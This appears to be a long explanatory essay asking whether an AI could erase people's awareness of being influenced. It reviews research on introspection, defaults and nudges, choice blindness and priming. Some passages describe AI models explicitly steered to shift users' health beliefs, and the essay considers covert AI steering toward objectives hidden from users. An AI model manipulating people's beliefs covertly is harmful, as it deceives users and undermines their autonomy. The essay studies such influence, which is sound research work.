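# Could an AI erase people's awareness of being influenced? Evidence on choice, belief and memory

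## What would it mean to erase someone's awareness of being influenced?

People's opinions and choices are influenced by other people, the wording of a question, the layout of a shop and, increasingly, AI systems that answer questions, recommend products and draft text. Awareness of influence is a person's correct belief that something moved them, and in which direction. Psychologists usually study it by changing part of a situation, observing what people do, and then asking them why they did it. A single conversational AI system can talk with millions of people and tailor its answers to each of them, and in experiments with AI writing tools, many users whose opinions shifted did not notice the shift. A harder question is whether such a system could take away awareness that a person already had. "Unaware" has several meanings, and the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

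### Influence is a difference that nobody sees

Influence is the difference between what a person believes or does after an exposure and what the same person would have believed or done without it. People can observe only the first of these. A woman who reads an article and comes to favour a toll on city-centre driving doesn't know what she would think if she had spent the half hour on something else. She may remember opposing the toll last month, but people change their minds for many reasons in a month, so the memory doesn't show that the article changed hers.

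Researchers estimate what people would have believed without an influence by comparing groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared conversations with AI models, some explicitly steered and some not, against a baseline in which participants used flip cards. On health topics, participants who talked with an explicitly steered model reversed their belief more often than either of the other groups. Participants whose model had no explicit steering were less likely than the flip-card group to strengthen their belief. Someone whose belief stays the same when it would otherwise have strengthened has no change to notice. Any such comparison also depends on the alternative chosen, and an alternative other than flip cards could have led to a different measured influence.

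In an invented example, 200 people write a short essay about the toll, and a lottery splits them into two groups of 100. One group writes alone, and 20 of them become one point more favourable to the toll on a rating scale. The other group writes with an AI assistant whose suggestions favour the toll, and 60 of them move one point. About 20 of those 60 would have moved anyway. If the AI pushed nobody the other way, it caused the change in the other 40 or so, about two in three of those who moved.

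*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this share the probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone who had both the exposure and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the exposure. Here it is (60 − 20) / 60, or two in three. The formula rests on two assumptions that, according to the paper, work on attribution rarely makes explicit: exposure is unrelated to how people would have responded anyway, and exposure never prevents the outcome. The lottery ensures the first, but nothing guarantees the second. If the AI put some people off the toll, two in three becomes a minimum. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives this minimum as 1 − 1/(risk ratio), and the risk ratio here is 60/20, or 3. At most, the AI might have put off all 20 of the people who would have moved by themselves, in which case all 60 movers changed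 because of it. For the same reason, averages can hide an influence. If 20 people had moved in each group, the AI might have done nothing, or it might have moved 20 people and held back a different 20.

None of the 60 movers can tell by introspection whether the AI changed their view. All of them wrote, thought a little, and found themselves somewhat more in favour. A mover who learned the results could reasonably put the odds that the AI changed her view at two in three, but she would be relying on a statistic, as an outsider would. The researchers cannot identify which movers the AI influenced either, but they can show that some movers are wrong about it. If 50 of the 60 deny that the AI had any effect, at most about 20 of those denials are true, so at least about 30 are false.

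### Five things a person may not know

When people call an influence hidden, they seldom specify what the target fails to see. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way in which the influence came about. If it is the way it came about, any AI-generated influence would count as manipulative unless someone declared its origin. For awareness a slightly different division is useful. Suppose that one of the essay writers with the slanted assistant is called Maria. She may fail to know any of the following:

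- That an attempt took place. She takes the assistant's suggestions for neutral help with her wording.
- That the attempt worked. She spots the slant, believes that she has discounted it, and moves a point all the same.
- What she believed before. If she no longer remembers opposing the toll, she sees no change that needs explaining.
- Where an idea came from. Psychologists call this kind of memory source memory. Maria remembers the argument about cleaner air and thinks that she read it in a newspaper, or that she thought of it herself.
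- Whether the choice was hers. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who caused an action or made a choice, and Maria may have it in full for an essay whose line of argument the assistant supplied.

Nobody can be expected to know everything about what influences them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates this with the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. The average smoker cannot explain why a picture of a diseased lung works, but can guess who put it there and roughly what it is for. Suppose that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings to get smokers to switch to drinking. The pictures and their psychological effect would be the same, but smokers would have good grounds to feel that someone had manipulated them. Not knowing who is trying to influence us, and for what purpose, is therefore more serious than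 not knowing how the influence works, which is nearly universal and mostly harmless.

### Never noticing, staying silent and losing the knowledge

A month after the essay, Maria says that nothing influenced her view of the toll. She may never have noticed the assistant's slant. She may have noticed it and still be aware of it, but prefer not to mention it. Or she may have noticed it at the time and since lost that awareness. Only the last case is erasure in the strict sense. An AI that keeps people from noticing its influence prevents awareness rather than erasing it, though this may be just as bad for them.

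Noticing a change without reporting it is common enough to have a name, covert detection. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, studied it in an experiment on choice blindness, in which people accept and explain an answer that they did not give. Their questionnaire offered participants several reasons for not mentioning a switched picture: they thought they had pressed the wrong key, thought the computer had failed, hesitated to say so, thought the switch was part of the experiment, or did not care. Someone who kept quiet out of politeness knew that the picture was wrong, whereas someone who thought she had pressed the wrong key had noticed the mismatch but mistaken its cause, so she had covert detection without awareness of influence.

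To demonstrate erasure, researchers would have to show that people were aware of the influence at one time and unaware of it later. They would also have to allow for ordinary forgetting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that on the first day 80 of 100 people in each of two groups can say that their assistant leaned towards the toll. A month later, 50 can still say so in the group that stopped using the assistant, and 30 in the group that kept using it. Of the 50 people in the second group who lost the awareness, forgetting would account for 30 and the AI for the other 20. Asking people the first time puts them on their guard and may fix the slant in their memory, so a careful study would question different, randomly chosen people on each occasion.

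### How researchers measure awareness

The mildest way to measure awareness is to ask an open question. Before revealing the trick, Grassi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. Open questions tend to understate awareness, because people leave out what seems trivial or embarrassing. More people report awareness when asked a direct question, such as "Did the assistant favour one side?", but some say yes because the question has just given them the idea. The risk of such false reports grows once the researchers have explained the deception, because participants can then easily claim to have seen through it.

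Direct questions can also underestimate awareness. The best evidence comes from research on inattentional blindness, the failure to report a plainly visible object while attending to something else. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In one, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line appeared to one side. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

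That figure could mean that about a quarter of the deniers had seen the line and the rest guessed, or that most had seen it faintly. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group, so hesitant deniers cannot explain the whole effect. A forced choice avoids relying on people's willingness to say yes, but it may overstate awareness, because information that never reaches consciousness can still influence a guess. Nartker and colleagues describe their results only as consistent with partial awareness.

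Researchers can measure the reluctance itself if they put the same question to people who had nothing to notice. A yes from someone who had the extra object on the screen is a hit, and a yes from someone who did not is a false alarm. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. d′ is 0 when people say yes equally often whether or not there was anything to see. In the last of the five experiments, the hit rate was 71% and the false-alarm rate about 7%, so d′ was 0.55 − (−1.45), or about 2. A more cautious group with 50% hits and 2% false alarms would have nearly the same d′, but would wrongly seem much less observant if only hits were counted.

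The same logic applies to AI, so a study needs a second group with a neutral assistant. Suppose that 30% of the people with a slanted assistant say that it was slanted, and 25% of the people with the neutral assistant say the same. Then d′ is only 0.15, which means the participants can barely tell the two assistants apart. Without the second group, the 30% could be mistaken for the share of people who were aware of the slant.

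But researchers can calculate d′ only if they know the right answer for each person. They can check whether Maria's assistant was slanted, and what she believed last month if somebody wrote it down, but nobody can check whether the slant influenced her. Awareness that an attempt worked is therefore the hardest of the five to score. Researchers can score it only across a group, as with the 50 denials, at least 30 of which had to be wrong.

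Researchers can measure bodily signals without asking participants anything. Grassi and colleagues tracked pupils, which widen with arousal and surprise. When the computer showed people the picture they had rejected as though they had chosen it, their pupils widened whether or not they objected. The researchers call this conclusive evidence of covert detection, which seems too strong. A wide pupil shows that the brain registered something unexpected, but a person can be surprised without knowing what was wrong. The two experiments had only 41 and 23 participants, and the researchers classed trials as noticed or unnoticed only afterwards. In the first experiment, just 11 people contributed data to the class with no report of any kind, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between people who noticed the switch but said nothing and people who didn't notice it.

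### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

Covert influence is influence that the person does not notice, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Manipulation is different, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A workable definition that draws on all three is intentional influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, offers reasons that a person can examine and reject.

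Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. They consider persuasion and coercion forthright, because an employee who hears an argument for working late and an employee who is threatened both understand what is happening. In their example, friends who put fine martinis in front of a man who shouldn't drink are tempting him, and the decision remains his. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober as a result, they have manipulated him, even though he is better off. If he knew that someone was trying to influence him, he could take that into account. Without that knowledge, he acts partly on other people's reasons while believing they are his own. AI research has taken up the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for disclosing manipulative tactics, defines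 AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulation is perfectly visible. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see exactly what he is doing, but she cancels the trip out of guilt anyway. Klenk also describes a marketing expert who has no plans for children. She understands why advertisements for baby products target her as she nears thirty and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt that she should stay childless. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also creates a logical problem. It implies that a car buyer who sees through a salesman's ploy was not manipulated, and so that no manipulation occurred, even though the salesman did just what he would have done to a more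 gullible customer.

Susser and colleagues reply that the daughter in the guilt trip example either could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted and was moved by bad reasons. This saves the definition but leaves no word for an influence that a person sees, could resist, and gives in to because someone has deliberately exploited a weakness. Klenk is more convincing here. The marketing expert also matters beyond the dispute over terminology, because she is influenced even though she knows about the attempt and understands the method.

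Influence can therefore be manipulative without being covert, or covert without being manipulative. An obvious guilt trip is still manipulation. An assistant that leans one way because of the text it learned from, with no intention behind the lean, can covertly influence thousands of people without manipulating any of them. Honest persuasion can also become covert over time. A man who accepts a good argument from a chatbot in June may act on its conclusion in December with no idea where it came from. The account of manipulation as hidden influence hardly applies to him, since nobody hid anything from him when he made up his mind. But by December he has lost the chance to take the influence into account, which is what Susser and colleagues thought awareness was good for.

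## Do people know when framing and surroundings steer their choices?

Much of what psychologists know about unnoticed influence comes from ordinary situations in which nobody lies, such as choosing from a row of goods on a table, filling in a form with one box already ticked, or answering a question worded in a particular way. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die. This fifty-point difference is visible only when the two groups are compared. Each student read one version and had no reason to imagine the other, so they had little basis for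 noticing the influence of the wording through introspection.

### Explaining a choice without seeing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, though this may feel like looking inward. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, their answers are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

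They found their most famous evidence by accident, while testing whether the smell of garments displayed in shops affected people's judgments. Smell had no effect, but they noticed that the order of the garments did. In one of these studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody named position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewers asked directly.

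In a less well-known study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the average rate of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%, so about half of the people who gave a target answer would probably have given it anyway. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third thought there had probably been an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had any real insight. Their reports look more like guesses than knowledge, because for some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others up to 2.44 times as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

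If people explain their own judgments as onlookers would, onlookers should be just as accurate. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job application for a post as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five factors: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee in the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each factor had affected each rating. Onlookers who had seen only a brief description of the factors predicted the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the onlookers' predictions correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the onlookers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a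 report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's.

The criterion is good, but the evidence that people fail it is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for just five details, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. They also considered the claim unfalsifiable, because if a correct report is attributed to a theory that happened to be right, no report can count against the claim. When they reanalysed the job-application study, they found what they regarded as clear evidence that the readers had access to their own reasons.

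Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Studies of situations picked this way can show that people make such mistakes, but not how often they make them in everyday life.

The stocking study can be read another way. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people were following a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to each new one that seems no worse than the last. Position affects her choice by setting the order in which she forms her impressions. Asked about position, she says that it had no effect, because she never considered it. Ben Newell and David Shanks, two psychologists sceptical of unconscious influence, made this argument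 in 2014, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical interpretations of the study mistake what introspection could be expected to reveal. The shopper's introspection may have been accurate, but she was still unaware of being influenced, because she could not have observed the effect of the arrangement from a single choice.

### What people can report

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. One has since appeared, with results that are much kinder to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of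 homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard model of such a choice, the value of a home is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchens 0.20 and the other attributes zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.555, so she chooses the first.

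The researchers used each person's choices to infer how much weight they gave each attribute, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute alone, and compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method completely correctly, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

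Morris and colleagues then repeated the onlooker test in a harder form. Each onlooker saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants were still more accurate than the onlookers, by 0.17 in average correlation for homes and 0.25 for films. Private memories, such as those of earlier searches for a flat, could explain this advantage without introspection, but that is less likely because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate. By Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, then, people do have some awareness of how they choose.

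These results are compatible with the stockings study, because the participants had an easier task. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every attribute they later reported on. They did not have to say whether the table's layout had affected them. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case. Across two studies, 727 people did tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself, and then said whether and how each bias had affected them. Their reports correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the actual effects, which is clearly better than no correlation but clearly weaker than the results for homes.

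Nisbett and Wilson's account of when people report accurately fits this pattern, even if their general pessimism doesn't. People do well when the cause is visible and makes sense as a reason, and there are few other plausible reasons. A man knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. People are bad at reporting the effects of position, order and comparison with whatever they judged just before, because these seem absurd as reasons. They also overlook small causes of large effects and things that didn't happen, such as a greeting that never came. Nisbett and another colleague interviewed insomniacs who blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated room. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on emergencies, people were less likely to help when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had affected them.

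Few people allow in advance for the effect of framing and surroundings on their choices. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, describe how people commonly rate themselves as less susceptible to bias than others. Someone who accepts that shop displays influence customers may well believe the displays don't influence her.

### Defaults that people know about

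A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves the options themselves, and their costs, essentially unchanged. The most studied nudge is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Nisbett and Wilson thought that many effects of surroundings depended on people not knowing about them. They expected that people who knew an option's position was swaying them would correct for it, and the effect would disappear. Critics of nudging have similarly argued that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Researchers can test both claims by telling people about the nudge.

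Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested whether warning people about a default changes its effect. They used hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. Some participants received a form with the boxes for life-prolonging treatment already ticked, and others received one with the boxes for comfort ticked. Among participants who got no warning, 46.9% of answers about specific treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was the default, an effect of 16.7 percentage points. Among those told beforehand that the researchers had assigned people to different defaults, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, an effect of 9.5 points.

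On these figures, the warning removed about two-fifths of the default's effect, which is a lot for a few sentences on a form, though Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the rest of the effect survived. Most of the change occurred among people whose form favoured prolonging life, perhaps because the warning helped them return to what they would otherwise have wanted. The warning was also fairly mild. Participants learned that boxes would be ticked in advance and that other people's forms had different boxes ticked, but not that ticked boxes tend to sway people, so they may not have realised that the default could influence them.

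The people who had received no warning were told about the defaults afterwards and then filled in a blank form. Their answers still differed by 11 points depending on the default they had first seen. Some may have wanted to be consistent, and others may have come to believe in their first answer. The defaults did not affect participants' overall goal for their care, and more than 75% chose comfort in every condition. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had firm views about that goal. When Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to seriously ill patients, defaults did affect the overall goal.

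An experiment with real money gave a similar result. For *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros each and asked how much they wanted to contribute to climate protection. A preselected contribution of 8 euros raised the amounts, although the average across the whole experiment was only 2.63 euros. Some students also read that the default might influence their decision, some that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and some both. The working paper called the evidence on the first message inconclusive, while the published version (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the messages significantly changed the default's effect. But with about 43 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have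 missed a considerable weakening of the default's effect.

In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the experiments on disclosure and found that most report that disclosing a nudge did not weaken its effect. He considers this weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers seldom established that disclosure made people more aware. In several studies, only about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what they had been told. People also notice some nudges without being told. In one student sample, 71% spotted an undisclosed default. In two other studies, about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected, and even when it was pointed out, just under 60% did.

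Suppose a default raises uptake by 24 percentage points among people who don't notice it and has no effect on people who do. If a third of people notice, the overall effect is 16 points. If disclosure raises that share to 60%, the effect falls to 9.6 points. Detecting that fall reliably would take nearly 1,000 people in each group, and most researchers would report that disclosure made no significant difference, even though awareness gives complete protection in this example. The fall is close to the one Loewenstein and colleagues observed. Theirs may have had a different cause, but the example shows that a non-significant result doesn't rule out even complete protection from awareness.

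Disclosure can even push people further. Michaelsen describes a message about a default that itself affected behaviour, nominally more than the default did, perhaps because people read it as a request. In another experiment, a disclosure reduced the share of participants giving part of a bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. So the claim that nudges work only when people are unaware of them is wrong as a general rule, but the experiments don't establish that knowing about a nudge is useless to the person being nudged. The same uncertainty applies to labels on AI-written advice.

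### How large are these influences?

Whether people notice a nudge matters less if the nudge has no effect. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If you picked one person who had been nudged and one who had not at random, the nudged person would score higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

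Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own data. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that adjusts for this bias. They obtained an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, the figure of 62% falls to 51%.

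The title overstates the result. An average over reminders, labels, rearranged shelves and defaults doesn't describe any one of them, and methods of correcting for missing studies are less reliable when the true effects vary as much as these do. Mertens and colleagues had found larger effects for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, than for changes to the information people received. Some defaults may well have a substantial effect while many other nudges have almost none. But the reanalysis removes any reason to assume that a typical small change in surroundings shifts people's choices by nearly half a standard deviation.

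### Priming, and what counts as unconscious

The boldest claims about surroundings came from research on priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects later behaviour. In a well-known 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences, which for some students contained words associated with old age. Those students then took about a second longer to walk down the corridor, apparently without knowing why. If this effect were dependable, almost any text could change how its readers move without their knowing.

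In *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students and timed them with infrared sensors rather than a stopwatch. The words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Students who had seen the words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters' behaviour may have influenced the students without either group noticing, but the original study had attributed the slower walking to the words. In 2014 a large collaboration led by Richard Klein repeated 13 psychological experiments across 36 samples. Most of the effects replicated, but the collaboration failed to replicate two priming findings, that glimpsing an American flag makes people more conservative and that seeing money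 makes them more favourable to the existing social system.

Even when an influence is real, researchers need a good measure of awareness before they can call it unconscious. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four criteria for such a measure. It should be reliable, meaning unaffected by things that have no bearing on the behaviour, such as embarrassment. It should be relevant, covering the information people actually used. It should be immediate, taken before people forget. And it should be sensitive, with the same cues present when people report as when they acted. A vague question at the end of a session fails on sensitivity. In the inattentional blindness experiments, people who had denied seeing anything could often say where the stimulus had been.

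The stockings interview was immediate, but it asked about position when shoppers may have been comparing the stockings as they went along, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. Most of the experiments on defaults test instead whether the default still works after disclosure, and many don't adequately measure who had noticed it. Surroundings do sometimes influence people without their noticing, but the effect is often small, and researchers have often claimed it on the basis of tests that could not have ruled out awareness. Some of the better evidence comes from the memorised word pairs, which raised the target answers by ten percentage points among students who could still recall the pairs but rarely gave them as a reason. The tests of 11 biases also provide some of it. People's reports correlated at 0.3 to 0.45 with how much the biases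 had moved them, so the reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the variation.

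## Do people notice when their own answers are switched?

The experiment with memorised word pairs compared groups, so it could not show that any one person's explanation was false. A student who says she named Tide because her mother uses it may be right. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues solved this problem by letting people make a choice, secretly handing them the option they had rejected, and asking why they had chosen it. A man who describes what attracted him to a face he turned down a few seconds earlier cannot be describing the reason for his choice.

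### The card trick

Strandberg (2020) describes the procedure in *The malleability of political attitudes*. The experimenter shows the participant two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter has hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He lays the photographs face down and slides the card from behind the chosen one across the table, while his sleeve covers the chosen photograph. The participant picks up the card, sees the face he rejected, and explains why he preferred it.

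Participants objected at the time to only about 13% of the switches. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found a similar rate, 16.9%, when they ran the test on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Before revealing the trick, Johansson and his colleagues asked their participants whether they would notice if someone swapped their choice, and almost all said yes.

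The explanations people gave for switched choices differed little from those they gave for real ones. Someone holding a photograph will tend to describe what she sees in it, whether or not she chose it, so the two sets of explanations could sound alike even if people who got their own choice back knew exactly why they had made it. It therefore doesn't follow from the similarity that people may be making up their explanations of real choices too, as Johansson and his colleagues suggested. The experiments on renting homes, which checked people's reports against their choices, found that they knew a good deal about their reasons.

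### Switched political answers

Preferring one stranger's face to another has few consequences. Researchers have since switched people's choices of jam and tea, witnesses' testimony and ratings of AI-written answers. When Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed some of the answers in a survey about moral issues, participants left more than half of the reversals uncorrected. But the researchers revealed the switches soon afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's views had changed for longer than a few minutes.

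*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reported two experiments that followed people for a week, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants used a tablet to mark, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal that the state take over schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint, so someone who had marked 80 might now see 25. Half of the participants only had to read out each statement and say where their mark was and what it meant. The other half also had to explain why they held that view. Participants could press a button to change an answer, and the experimenter pointed this out if they hesitated.

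Participants corrected about half of the switched answers in both experiments. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Where they had not corrected a switched answer, their views had moved towards it. Across the two experiments, the average shift after a few minutes was about 20 points among those who had only acknowledged the answer and 30 points among those who had argued for it. A week later, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. By then, 41% of these views in the first experiment and 47% in the second had crossed the midpoint, compared with 12% and 17% of views where the answer had not been switched.

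People had been less confident about the switched answers they let stand than about those they corrected, and weakly held views may drift further even without a switch. But the tablet chose which answers to switch at random, so comparing all the switched answers, corrected or not, with the unswitched ones gives a better estimate of the influence. By that measure, the switches moved people's views by 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. The effect is modest, but the average includes the half of the switches that people corrected, and people saw the false mark on the screen only once.

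The larger shift among people who argued for the false answer also needs care, because they corrected about 55% of their switches, compared with about 45% among people who only acknowledged their answers. The answers they let stand were therefore a more select set. Out of 100 switches, the people who only acknowledged their answers would let 55 stand, with an average shift of 20 points and a total of 1,100. The people who argued would let 45 stand. If having to argue led them to correct ten more switches, and those ten would not have moved anyone's view, the remaining 45 would average about 24 points even if arguing had no other effect. The actual average was 30, so selection could explain up to about four of the ten extra points.

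Across all the switches, people who argued shifted only about 3 points more than the others in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who spent longer arguing for a switched answer they had not corrected did not shift more. Arguing for a false answer probably strengthens its effect, but the evidence is weaker than the near-doubling after a week suggests.

Strandberg and colleagues don't consider the shift irrational. A participant who half remembers marking 80 and can see a mark at 30 has two pieces of evidence about her opinion. If she weighs them equally, she will settle on 55, a shift of 25 points, which is about what the researchers observed a few minutes after the switch. On this account, people work out what they think partly from what they have said before, and the tablet showed them a false record. Participants who did better on three short puzzles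 that invite a quick wrong answer corrected more of the switches, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

### From single answers to votes

*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments carried out before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, and the researchers moved many of the answers towards the middle of the scale. In New York, where 122 people took part, an experimenter secretly pasted a slip with the false answers over the real ones. Participants corrected only 12% of the switches they discussed. When the researchers then told them that most of their answers were open-minded, 94% offered reasons for this. Yet they rated the two candidates' competence much as a control group did. In an online version with 498 people, the switches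 again left overall opinions of the candidates unchanged, and Clinton and Trump supporters corrected them equally often. The paper notes that an earlier Swedish study had found a change in voting intentions.

Online, participants corrected 41% of the switches, more than three times the rate in New York. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people can easily believe a website has garbled their answers, but don't expect answers on paper to change. The online participants had also been told to review their answers. The correction rate therefore depends heavily on the procedure, and no single figure describes how often people miss changes to their own answers.

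In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried to change votes directly, shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. Trained magicians questioned 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires, switched some of their answers, then added up the false answers to argue that the person belonged on the other side. Participants noticed something wrong with 40% of the switched answers they were asked to justify, and none changed their voting intention. Another 3,106 people completed an online version, which ended by telling them that an algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Of those whose answers had been switched, 5.0% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group. Given the sample sizes, an effect much larger than 3 percentage points is unlikely.

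The online participants asked to change 45% of their switched answers and about 7% of the others. That gives a d′ of about 1.35, so as a group they could tell the two apart fairly well. Even among the 816 people who didn't ask to change either of their two switched answers, 60% had rated their confidence lower for both of those answers than for both real ones after seeing them. By chance, this would happen to about one person in six. This was partly because the computer had moved the switched answers close to the middle of the scale, and people tend to be less sure of middling views. But when Rieznik and colleagues compared only answers of similar strength, average confidence was still 74 out of 100 for the switched answers and 80 for the real ones.

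They call this unconscious detection, meaning only that the participants' actions showed no awareness of the switch. Some may have had a conscious doubt but not acted on it. Others may have been unsure of the answer because they didn't hold that opinion, without suspecting a switch.

### Noticing without saying so

These studies usually treat a switch as unnoticed if the participant doesn't object. The obvious explanation for a real failure to notice would be that people forgot what they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested this with 88 people, who rated how likeable they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale and then explained ten of their ratings. The computer had changed three of these ratings by three points each. Participants objected to 40.5% of the changes. The researchers then told them that some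 ratings were false and asked them to recall the originals.

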